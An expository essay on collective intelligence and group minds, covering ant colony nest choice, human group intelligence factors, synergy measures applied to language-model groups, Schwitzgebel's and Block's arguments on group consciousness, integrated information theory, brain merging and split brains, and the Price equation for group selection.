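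Experimenters can give the same task to an ant colony and to one of its workers. *Temnothorax* ants nest in small cavities and look for a new home when someone destroys the old one. They prefer dark interiors and narrow entrances. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) offered colonies a choice between a darker nest, A, and a brighter one with a narrower entrance, B, and then added decoys. A decoy might resemble B but be brighter. Because it is worse than B, it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* explains that people and other animals often drift towards B anyway, presumably because the decoy makes B look good. The decoys did not affect the colonies' choices.

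Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, also tested isolated workers. After experience of an unattractive decoy, the workers switched their preference between the two good nests, while intact colonies kept theirs. This is probably because a decoy can mislead an ant only after she has visited several nests, and a colony often settles on a nest before many of its ants have done so. The colony's consistency therefore depends partly on its members not knowing about the other nests, so it is hard to attribute to an ability of the individual ants.

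Workers also cope badly with many options. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) reports earlier work in which single ants mostly chose the better of two nests, but chose more randomly among four good nests and four poor ones. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight. In the paper's own experiment, single ants took longer to decide with two nests available than with one, as one would expect if they went back and forth comparing them. Colonies took less time with two. This makes sense if different ants assess each nest and the colony moves to whichever gathers support first, because the faster of two assessments tends to finish sooner than either would on average alone. The results didn't fit this explanation perfectly, since colonies that chose the good nest were no quicker than colonies offered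 only the good nest. Colonies were also no more accurate than single ants in this experiment. When both nests were available, colonies chose the poor one about 18 per cent of the time, and single ants about 16 per cent.

A colony can pick the better of two nests even if hardly any of its ants compare them. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) modelled ants that never compare nests. Each ant recruits others to a nest if it meets her own standard, and otherwise keeps searching. More ants reject the poorer nest, so support builds up at the better one. In tests at the University of Bristol, colonies chose the best nest even though very few ants made repeated visits to both. Of the ants that first visited the nearer nest, 41 per cent later switched to the farther one.

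When one nest is clearly better than the other, single ants choose better than colonies do. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* attributes this to colonies putting less effort into comparison. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows with a model that a group whose members copy one another can change its preferences when the number of options changes, because the best strength of copying depends on that number. These failures count against calling colonies rational, but they are still evidence of something at the level of the group, because if the same ants do worse together on an easy choice, the way they interact must explain why.

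Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a colony with a lone worker. Worker ants rarely decide anything alone in nature, and they didn't evolve to live alone. An isolated ant that visits every nest may be doing something it would seldom do in its colony, so the experiments compare a colony with an ant in an unusual situation rather than with ants as they behave within the colony.

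### Does a group of people have an intelligence score?

A human group's own contribution is harder to isolate, because its members talk, argue and defer to whoever sounds confident. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, borrowed a method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave them a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the variation in their scores.

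More surprisingly, this factor had little to do with how clever the members were. Its correlation with their average intelligence was about 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between groups. It was more closely related to how evenly the members shared the talking and how well they could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

By contrast, Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking didn't help. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed published data and judged the support for a general factor to be weak. They suggested that artefacts, such as some participants making little effort, could produce some of the correlations. If a few groups don't try at any of the tasks, their low scores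 on all of them will look like a general lack of ability.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skills did. This is by far the largest body of evidence, so the factor is difficult to dismiss as an accident of the early samples. Woolley is a co-author, though, and an independent analysis would carry more weight. How much individual intelligence contributes seems less settled.

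Even a solid general factor wouldn't be evidence of a group mind. Suppose each group's score on every task were the average of its members' scores. Clever people do better on most tasks, so groups with more of them would too, and a general factor would appear without any interaction. The test therefore depends on the claim that group scores are only weakly linked to members' intelligence, which Bates and Gupta dispute. Reading emotions is also an individual ability. A group may do well because it contains people who are good at working with others, which would still explain its success by its members. Moving the same people between groups would help to show whether success depends on the individuals or on how they are combined.

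### Information that only the whole carries

Some researchers look for group-level organisation directly, by testing whether the state of the whole predicts something that the states of its parts, taken one at a time, don't. Their basic tool is mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

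Imagine two players who each hold up a red or a green card once a minute. If their cards matched last minute, they match again, and if they differed, they differ again. The colours are otherwise random, and matching and differing pairs are equally likely at the start. Anyone who sees only one player's card learns nothing about whether the cards will match next minute, but anyone who sees both knows for certain. With A and B for the two cards now, and M for whether the cards match next minute,

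I(A; M) = 0, I(B; M) = 0, I(A, B; M) = 1 bit.

Whether two such values differ is their exclusive-or, and the one bit that the pair carries and neither card does is called synergy.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a practical test for larger groups. Take some feature V of the whole, such as whether the cards match, and compute

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

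where Xᵢ,ₜ is the state of member i at time t. A positive Ψ means that the feature predicts its own future better than the members do separately. For the card players, Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A value of zero or below settles nothing, because the sum counts information again for every member that carries it. If both players showed the same colour for ever and V were that colour, Ψ would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

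Such numbers can mislead in at least two ways. Ψ would still be 1 if the players never interacted and just read their colours from a list that somebody had prepared in advance. The number of possible combinations also grows very quickly with the number of players. Twenty players have about a million, far more than most experiments could sample, and sparse data can look like synergy by chance. The bit carried by two players' cards is also no evidence that the pair feels anything, although integrated information theory uses related ideas to explain consciousness.

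Riedl (2025) applied measures of this kind to groups of language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. The models played a game in which each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate and learned only whether the last total was too high or too low. If ten models are over the target by ten and each subtracts ten, the total ends up ninety below it. They would do better if some adjusted and others kept their numbers, but the feedback doesn't indicate which models should adjust.

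Riedl randomly varied the instructions. With plain instructions, the groups showed strong synergy over time but little coordination between members. When he gave each model a persona, a short description of a character to play, stable differences appeared between the members. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions became complementary and better directed at the target. Controls are needed because all the models react to the same feedback, so their guesses could move together even if none of them took account of the others. Baselines without coordination didn't reproduce the results, and neither did patterns over time alone. The results also held with other measures of emergence and other ways of estimating entropy, which is used to calculate mutual information.

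Because Riedl varied the instructions at random, his study supports a causal claim better than correlations between existing groups do. But telling members to think about the others also changes what each member does, so his intervention could be described either as organising the group or as making its members more considerate.

### Whose goal is it?

Theiner considers it hardly controversial that shoals, swarms and human teams are collectively intelligent in the modest sense that they respond flexibly to their surroundings. Showing that a group has cognitive states of its own requires a further argument. If cognition means processing information in a way that guides behaviour, the case for group cognition is strong in fish and fairly good in bees and ants.

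Wilson's rival reading, the social manifestation thesis, is that individuals have some psychological properties that show only when they belong to a certain kind of group, but the properties are still theirs. This fits the ants quite well, since a worker surrounded by nestmates can follow a recruiter instead of touring every nest, but it fits the fish less well, because a shiner in a shoal still doesn't sense which way the water darkens. A follower of Wilson could answer that the shoal doesn't sense it either and merely turns, like the sledge. That disagreement is about what counts as cognition, and more experiments on fish are unlikely to settle it.

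These experiments provide weaker evidence that groups have goals than that they process information. Woolley's team chose the puzzles and Riedl chose the target, so a group could succeed at either task without having goals of its own. The swarm is a stronger candidate for having a goal. Anyone who accepts Dennett's test of agency can say that it wants a good home, because that assumption predicts where it will go. But dispositions that scouts inherited from earlier colonies predict the same thing, and the nest-box trials weren't designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

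Better evidence would come from a group that kept pursuing a goal after its usual methods failed, especially a goal that its members didn't already have and nobody had assigned to them. For example, a team might meet again, without being asked or paid, to finish a puzzle the experimenters had taken away. That would be some evidence, but one would still have to check whether each member simply wanted to know the answer.

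## Would a group mind have experiences of its own, and how many minds would it be?

A group could pursue a goal that nobody had assigned to it and still feel nothing. Philosophers call this kind of experience "phenomenal consciousness". A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being, as there presumably is for a bat and isn't for a table. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, distinguishes experience from awareness, which means having information available for use. He thinks groups can literally be aware of things, as the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation. His university also has something like sleep, because during vacations the offices close, the servers send automatic replies, and only an emergency such as a press scandal interrupts this.

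### The United States as a candidate

Materialists explain experience by the way matter is organised, without appeal to an immaterial soul. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that they should accept that the United States has a stream of experience in addition to those of its inhabitants, though most of them would dislike this conclusion. He argues that the usual materialist reasons for thinking that rabbits and intelligent aliens are conscious apply to the country too, but he doesn't claim outright that it is conscious.

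He begins with two invented species. The supersquids of Sirius think with a thousand tentacles that signal to one another with light, and they can detach the tentacles and send them across the sea without interrupting their thoughts. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, but instead of neurons they have ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps. No single insect is clever, yet the antheads appreciate Shakespeare and win elections. Both species behave much as people do, so a materialist who denied that they were conscious merely because of the gaps between their parts would seem to be prejudiced in favour of physically continuous bodies.

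High intelligence isn't necessary for consciousness either. Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious, so they should say the same of a supersquid or an anthead with a rabbit's abilities. If brains aren't special for being in one piece or for being clever, they must be special for some other reason. Materialists usually mention large amounts of organised information processing, self-monitoring and flexible, goal-directed responses to the environment.

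Schwitzgebel thinks that the United States has all of these. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans look at is the work of other people. If one part in 300 of this stimulation counts as information passing between people, the total is

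3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴,

the same as for the brain. This is generous to the country, because neighbouring cells in an eye mostly respond to the same thing, and nobody learns much from looking at a wall that somebody else painted years ago. But the country doesn't have to match a human brain. Mice have fewer than 10⁸ neurons.

The information also has to be organised, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States meets this condition because its army goes around mountains instead of crashing into them, it watches space for dangerous asteroids, its Census Bureau counts its people and its State Department announces its positions to other countries. Whether these examples are enough depends on how broadly we describe the kind of organisation required. "Self-monitoring" covers both a census every ten years and the moment-to-moment monitoring in a rabbit's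 brain, and a materialist could hold that only the second kind matters. Schwitzgebel would then ask for a reason that didn't also exclude the aliens from being conscious.

Schwitzgebel answers several philosophers' objections in a similar way. Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires very fast, synchronised activity, which the country lacks. Schwitzgebel replies that a planet-sized alien might still be conscious even if its thoughts took hours to cross its brain. Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations, like a thermometer's, depend on other conscious beings and so have no meaning of their own. Schwitzgebel answers that a thermometer's users are outside it, whereas citizens are parts of the country, as the insects are parts of an anthead.

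David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the country might owe its abilities mainly to the abilities of its people and only slightly to the relations between them. In the extreme case, an anthead would be run by two little people chatting in its hump, and it is easy to deny that such a creature has any experience beyond theirs. Chalmers's suggestion resembles the test that the shoals of fish passed, where interaction among the fish explained what no single fish could do. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit also owes much of what it can do to its parts, since its visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then pass on the result. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two, though this doesn't settle how much of what the country does comes from the exchange.

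Other objectors say that the country isn't an organism because it doesn't reproduce. Schwitzgebel answers that nations do reproduce by splitting, as the United States split from Great Britain. He adds that reproduction shouldn't matter, because people who greatly extended their lives and stopped having children would still be conscious. If that is right, a group would not need to reproduce to have experiences.

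Most of these replies assume that the aliens would be conscious, so the argument is only as secure as that assumption. A materialist who isn't sure that the antheads would be conscious can be at least as unsure about the United States. Schwitzgebel wonders whether he has given grounds for believing that a country is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find better criteria, or a reason to distrust general theories of mind.

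### A billion people with radios

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, had already used a similar case to argue in the opposite direction. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads to worry and to saying "ouch". Block imagines that the Chinese government gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and has them operate an artificial body for an hour. Each person follows one simple rule. For example, when the satellites overhead display the letter G and a particular signal arrives, one citizen presses a certain button and changes the display to M. Together, the rules make the body respond exactly as some particular person would. Functionalism therefore seems to imply that the whole system feels pain when the body is injured, which Block finds absurd.

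In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the longer paper this passage comes from, Block calls the fault liberalism, meaning that a theory attributes minds to things that have none. The opposite fault, chauvinism, is denying minds to things that have them. He argues that no version of functionalism can avoid both.

A natural reply is that a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have experiences either. Block answers that people know from their own case that brains can have experiences, but they don't know this about radio networks. He adds that the network's screams don't indicate pain, because its designers built it to imitate someone who screams. This second answer doesn't apply to the United States, since nobody designed it to imitate a person. But the United States behaves much less like a person than Block's system does.

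The figure of a billion is also doubtful. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that a system like Block's would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people to capture the complexity of a mind. The number is so large because each person handles one entry in a table of the whole system's states, and even a hundred million on-off switches have about 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Nobody can picture a crowd of that size, so intuitions about it may be worth little. But if each person stood in for a single neuron, about 10¹¹ people would be enough. That is a hundred times the population Block assumed, but one can more or less imagine a crowd of that size.

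Block and Schwitzgebel largely agree about what follows from what, but Block finds the conclusion too absurd to accept without independent support for functionalism, while Schwitzgebel doubts that absurdity is a good guide here. It is common sense that a radio network feels nothing, but also that talkative Martians with no neurons would feel something. So Block has to explain which feature of neurons matters, and neither he nor John Searle, who makes a similar case about machines built from beer cans, has said much about that. Intuitions about groups also vary. List cites a study by Knobe and Prinz in which people were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups, but also later work by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian suggesting that this reluctance depends partly on culture.

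### Can a conscious whole have conscious parts?

A materialist could accept that the supersquids are conscious but deny that the United States is, on the grounds that one conscious being can't be part of another. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, took this view in 1965 when he stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain divides into parts that can each feel pain. Schwitzgebel notes that Putnam's only argument was that he wanted to rule out swarms of bees as single subjects of pain. Block's counterexample is a person whose brain takes in tiny conscious creatures, each of which decides to do the work of one neuron. The person would talk and behave as before, but under Putnam's rule they would no longer be conscious.

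Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, includes a rule of the same kind but gives it a theoretical basis. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, which it measures by a quantity called Φ. List explains a simplified version. Divide the system's components into two sets, A and B. Hold the present state of A fixed, set B at random, and calculate how uncertain this makes the next state of A, in bits. That gives EI(B→A), the influence of B on A. EI(A→B) is the same for the other direction. Then

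Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

at the system's weakest division, the one where this sum is smallest in proportion to the size of the smaller set.

Two switches that copy each other have a Φ of 2, one bit in each direction, because each one's next state depends entirely on the other's present state. Two switches that each reverse their own state have a Φ of 0. If two copying pairs are not connected to each other, each pair has a Φ of 2, but the set of four has a Φ of 0 because separating the pairs breaks no connection.

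The theory needs a further rule because integration is so common. A brain without any one of its neurons is still highly integrated, and even two people in conversation are slightly integrated. If every such system had its own experience, a single head would contain a vast number of almost identical subjects. Tononi therefore proposed an exclusion postulate, under which only the system with the highest Φ in a nested set is conscious. The cerebral cortex is more integrated than the whole brain, so the cortex is conscious and the whole brain is not. Human brains are presumably more integrated than the groups they belong to, so the members of a group would be conscious but the group would not.

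Schwitzgebel draws a strange consequence from the theory. Suppose that each voter's brain has a Φ of 100, and that an election with very many ballot measures connects the voters so closely that the electorate's Φ reaches 99.9. If one more postal ballot raises it to 100.1, all the voters lose consciousness at once, even though they keep talking about the election and insisting that they are awake, and the connections inside their heads are no weaker than before. These figures are invented, but the theory implies that some such threshold exists.

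Probably no real election would come close to this, as a defender could point out. The problem is that, even in principle, such a small change outside a person's head could make such a large difference. Tononi defends the postulate by arguing that it is simpler and that it would be absurd for a third mind to arise when two people talk. Schwitzgebel finds it odd to rely on common sense about the third mind, because the theory also implies that a photodiode has a tiny amount of consciousness. And simplicity doesn't obviously favour leaving out wholes. Few people would say that hydrogen atoms are superfluous because protons and electrons already exist.

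François Kammerer offers materialists a narrower ban on conscious wholes with conscious parts. *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (Schwitzgebel 2015) explains its appeal for someone who accepts that groups have all the structural features of conscious beings but still wants to deny that they are conscious. Roughly, the principle says that a group isn't conscious if it functions as it does because of its members' own conscious thoughts about what it is doing. This would rule out consciousness in a country run by officials who think about the country. It would not rule out consciousness in a brain containing tiny creatures that imitated neurons and knew nothing about the brain, so Kammerer can avoid Block's counterexample.

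Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, doubts that this principle rules out real groups, because much of what a country does comes from people who aren't thinking about the country, such as shoppers and lorry drivers. Schwitzgebel also objects that the principle makes a group's experience depend, implausibly, on details inside its members' heads, and that it seems designed to produce the answer Kammerer wants. Unlike Putnam's ban, though, the principle can explain why the antheads and the United States might differ.

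### How integrated is a company?

List reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a ban. He argues that today's group agents have a low Φ, far below that of a mouse, and so have almost no experience. A large organisation usually consists of departments that could carry on for some time without one another, like the unconnected pairs of switches. Its board might be more integrated, but if some directors began to behave at random, the others would adjust and keep much of its work going. Most of the information processing also happens inside individual heads, and the links between them contribute only moderately.

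The point about departments is the most persuasive, since Φ depends on the weakest division. The point about individual heads is less persuasive, because Φ counts the bits that cross a division, and a small share of a very large total could still be a lot of bits. Nobody has calculated Φ for a company. A system of 300 components can be divided in two in about 10⁹⁰ ways, and for a real organisation it isn't clear what the components are. List's conclusion is an informed guess about a quantity that scientists can't yet measure even in brains.

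List's argument also depends on integrated information theory, for which he gives two pieces of evidence. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to produce no experience, which fits its less integrated organisation. And when researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and complex in conscious people, but local or uniform in people who have lost consciousness. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that has a very high Φ, the theory's measure of integration, and only does mechanical arithmetic. Hardly anyone would think it conscious. List replies that his argument only requires a high Φ to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

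Other theories make group consciousness more plausible. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central exchange makes it available to many specialised processes, and a well-run organisation could have such an exchange. List objects that the theory explains access to information but not why there should be any experience of it. Theories that require thoughts about one's own thoughts would also count some groups as conscious, but they risk excluding dogs and perhaps chimpanzees. So List has a reasonable case that present-day companies feel nothing, but it depends on which theory is right, and it doesn't apply to groups whose members are much more closely linked than colleagues are.

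### Joining two brains

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose connecting people's brains so closely that each person can use what the others know, much as the two halves of one brain share information. An economist who merged with a physicist might notice a parallel between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Merged groups would also have less trouble with free riders, because their members would come to want the same things.

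The simplest way to merge two minds would be to run artificial connections directly from one brain to the other. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a brain, has 200–250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola think a merger would need a similar order of magnitude, probably at least millions. The devices they surveyed had far fewer. One that let a paralysed person control a robotic hand used 96 electrodes, and cochlear implants generally use 16 to 22. Sotala and Valpola regard closing the gap as a matter of scaling up existing techniques, though it would take at least a ten-thousandfold increase.

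Sotala and Valpola prefer a more gradual route through what they call an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex. First, each person receives a device that processes information in the way the cortex does. This assumes that all areas of the cortex use variations of one method. They support the assumption with experiments in which the hearing area of a young animal's brain learned to handle signals from the eyes. Over months or years, brain and device learn what each other's signals mean. Memories may then spread into the device, as they normally move between areas of the brain, and the device could take over more functions as the brain ages. Finally, two people link their devices, perhaps through a standard interface that each has already learned to use.

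Bandwidth matters for Sotala and Valpola because they adopt the biased competition model of attention. In this model, each area of the cortex may have several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas favour one of them. Because the areas influence one another, they tend to settle on the same object, which becomes the focus of attention. With a few connections between two brains, one could send the other a message, which the second would treat as one more input. With enough connections, each brain could sway which interpretation wins in the other, and both would settle on the same object. Sotala and Valpola expect that there would then be a single conscious process with access to both people's knowledge.

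So a merger depends on more than the amount of information exchanged. Sotala and Valpola also describe a very fast link that conveys tastes, images and abstract ideas between people who remain separate. A merger differs in that each side helps to determine what the other attends to. Even that may not be enough, since two people in an intense argument also direct each other's attention, though much more slowly. Sotala and Valpola don't assume that a merger must end in one stream of attention. An exocortex might keep several streams from interfering with one another while they all drew on the same memories, in which case "one mind" would accurately describe only the memories.

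Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that the proposal leaves out most of the engineering, and nobody knows whether the result would be sane. They also say that their account covers the mechanisms of consciousness, not why experience exists at all. Their main reason for expecting joined brains to merge two minds is that surgically cutting a brain's connections seems to split one mind into two.

### Split brains and joined twins

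Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. When researchers flashed a picture on the left side of these patients' visual field, it reached only the right half of the brain. The patients would say that nothing had appeared, because the left half usually controls speech, but their left hand could pick out the object in the picture. Michael Gazzaniga, who did much of this work, concluded that the operation leaves two minds in one head. Sotala and Valpola rely on his 2005 review.

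Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients and found that both could report whether a shape had appeared, and where, across the whole visual field, about equally well in speech or with either hand. If there were two minds, each seeing half of the field, the one that controlled speech should have missed everything on the left. But the patients couldn't say whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that a split-brain patient is one conscious subject whose perception is divided.

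Critics, including Gazzaniga, replied that two minds could produce the same results. Each half of the brain has some control over both arms, and one half can cue the other through small movements of the eyes or body. Some pathways below the cortex also survive the operation, and patients have years to learn how to use them. Two patients are also a small sample. The deeper difficulty is that we can tell from reports and hand movements which information is available for which action, but not how many subjects have the experiences, because two subjects who share enough information can behave like one.

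Both readings weaken the case for a simple rule about bandwidth. If Pinto and colleagues are right, a person can lose some 200 million connections and remain a single subject, so it is less clear that adding that many would turn two subjects into one. If the surviving pathways explain the patients' unity, a fairly small number of connections in the right place might be enough to produce a single subject.

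Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors have reported that one twin can sometimes tell what the other is seeing or feeling. According to one report, Tatiana dislikes ketchup and has tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. Most of the evidence comes from observations like these, and researchers have published few controlled tests. But nobody who knows the twins seems to doubt that there are two of them, with different tastes and personalities. If the reports are accurate, a neural link can let two people share sensations without merging them, at least when they have grown up with it.

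### Must the number of minds be a whole number?

Suppose surgeons joined Albert's brain to Bob's one fibre at a time. There are two subjects at first and, if Sotala and Valpola are right, one after 200 million fibres. If the number must always be either one or two, adding some single fibre reduces it from two to one, which is about as hard to believe as the effect of the extra ballot.

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson argue that, on most naturalistic theories, consciousness arises from complicated processes that can be partly present or partly joined, so there could be cases where the number of subjects is between one and two, or where there is no exact number. People are easy to count because vertebrates normally have one fairly unified brain per body, which may be an accident of biology. Many readers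 won't be able to imagine being one and a third subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this may be contradictory, since it requires finding the one definite way things feel to something for which there is no such way. People can't imagine how a bat experiences echoes either, but bats may still experience them.

In *Combining Minds* (2019), Luke Roelofs argues that minds can overlap or form parts of larger minds, with one experience belonging to more than one subject. Suppose Krista's taste of ketchup is experienced together with what she sees and also together with what Tatiana hears, but nobody experiences the sight and the sound together. Counting one subject would wrongly combine the sight with the sound, while if we count two separate subjects, we have to give the taste to only one of them or treat it as two tastes. It seems simpler to say that two subjects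 share one taste. This keeps the number of subjects whole but gives up the idea that every experience belongs to exactly one subject.

The same idea changes what it could mean for a group to have experiences. Schwitzgebel's United States would have its own stream of experience, which no citizen feels. A group that overlapped with its members in Roelofs's sense might instead share some of their experiences. This would make the source of the group's experiences less mysterious, but we would still need to explain why a group should count as the owner of its members' pains when a random set of strangers doesn't.

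### Whose interests count?

The number of subjects makes a moral difference. Suppose a company with 500 employees goes bankrupt, and each employee suffers a loss of 10 on some scale of wellbeing. If the company is an agent without experience, and only experience makes something matter for its own sake, the total loss is 5,000. Adding more for the company would count the employees' losses twice. If the company is a separate subject and itself suffers distress of 10, the total is 5,010, because its distress is additional to the employees' losses.

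List draws the first conclusion about real groups. He and Pettit had argued that organisations should be responsible for what they do but shouldn't have the same rights as people, and critics asked why, if both are agents in the same sense. List replies that only beings capable of experience matter in their own right. An oil company should answer for its spills, but its rights have to serve the rights and interests of individuals. He applies this to the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which extended free-speech rights in political campaigns to corporations. He argues that giving corporations these rights can be justified only if it benefits individuals.

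Someone who thinks it bad in itself to frustrate any agent's goals would object to this reasoning and give the company's goals some weight even if it feels nothing. Others object that a lack of experience removes responsibility as well as rights. *What it might be like to be a group agent* discusses Baddorf's argument that collectives can't be conscious, so they have no minds, and so they can't be accountable for anything. List's view requires accountability to depend on agency alone, which is easier to accept when accountability means paying for the damage than when it means deserving blame.

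Overlapping subjects make the total harder to calculate. If the company shared its employees' distress in Roelofs's sense, the same 5,000 units would belong to both the company and its employees, and it is unclear whether the total should be 5,000 or 10,000. Roelofs and Jeff Sebo consider this problem in *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus*. Counting a shared pain twice seems right when two subjects share little else, since it spoils two lives, but wrong when they share nearly everything, because there is hardly more than one life to spoil. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that the value of an experience may depend on the whole mental life it belongs to, so its weight could change gradually as two minds come to share more.

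Under the exclusion postulate, group consciousness would be disastrous for the members. If the 500 employees formed a more integrated system than any of their brains, there would be one subject instead of 500, and nobody would notice, because the employees would behave as before. The mergers that Sotala and Valpola describe could also reduce the number of subjects, though people might at least choose to merge. Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing two minds to merge would amount to murder, and whether the resulting mind would have to keep the promises each had made. If there is no exact answer to how many subjects remain, these questions may have no exact answers either, but courts would still have to decide who was responsible for debts made before the merger.

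## How does selection act on groups whose members are also selected?

A company and its employees can each prosper at the other's expense. A similar conflict arises in evolution when animals compete with their groupmates while their groups compete with other groups. A bird that gives alarm calls may help its flock survive but leave fewer chicks than the silent birds around it. Calling spreads if the advantage that flocks with many callers have over other flocks outweighs the disadvantage that callers have within their own flock.

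In the first half of the twentieth century, according to *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020), biologists routinely explained traits as being good for the species. They overlooked that such traits could lose out within a group. V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals hold back from breeding so that their group won't outgrow its food supply. But an animal that doesn't hold back leaves more young, which inherit its lack of restraint. George Williams, whose *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) turned most of the field against such explanations, warned that a benefit to a group may be only a by-product. He contrasted a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer. If each deer runs fast to save itself, the herd will be fast too, even without selection among herds.

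### Price's equation for groups

George Price published an equation for selection in 1970 and extended it in 1972 to cover selection both among groups and among their members. In a population that lives in groups, p is the share of a group's members that cooperate, and W is the group's fitness, meaning the average number of offspring per member. A bar over a letter, or E( ), means the average over all groups, weighted by group size, and Δ means the change from one generation to the next.

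Groups with high fitness contribute more to the next generation, so each group's new share, p + Δp, counts in proportion to its W. The new share of cooperators in the whole population is therefore

p̄′ = E[W(p + Δp)] / W̄.

Multiplying by W̄ and then subtracting W̄p̄ from both sides gives

W̄Δp̄ = E(Wp) − W̄p̄ + E(WΔp).

Since E(Wp) − W̄p̄ is the definition of the covariance of W and p, this becomes

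W̄Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E(WΔp).

In the Price equation, mean fitness times the change in a trait equals the covariance of group fitness with the group's trait, plus the average change within groups, weighted by fitness. The covariance is positive when groups with more cooperators tend to have more offspring per member. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, reads the covariance as selection between groups and the other term as selection within them. Reading the second term this way assumes that offspring inherit their parents' traits exactly. If they don't, the term also includes copying errors.

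The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's explanation that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. In his view, the equation is useful because it gives a fully general definition of selection.

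### Cooperation that loses in every group and still spreads

Suppose that one group of ten animals has eight cooperators and another group of ten has two. If p is the fraction of cooperators in a group, each non-cooperator in that group has 1 + 2p offspring on average, and each cooperator has 0.5 fewer. The animals reproduce asexually, and offspring behave like their parent.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
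|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Total offspring | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 16.8 (76.4%) | 1.8 (13.8%) | 18.6 (53.1%) |

The cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain overall, because most of them live in the group that grows faster. Average fitness is 2.2 in group A and 1.3 in group B, with a mean of 1.75. Each group's fitness differs from the mean by 0.45 and its share of cooperators by 0.3, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. The within-group term is the average of 2.2 × −0.036 and 1.3 × −0.062, which is −0.08. The change in the whole population is then

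Δp̄ = (0.135 − 0.08) / 1.75 ≈ 0.031,

which takes the cooperators' share from 50 to 53.1 per cent.

If each group instead has five cooperators, the groups have the same fitness and the same share of cooperators, so the covariance is zero and only the losses within groups remain. Cooperators have 1.5 offspring each and the others have 2, so the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 42.9 per cent. The animals and the costs are the same as before, but selection between groups has no effect unless the groups differ.

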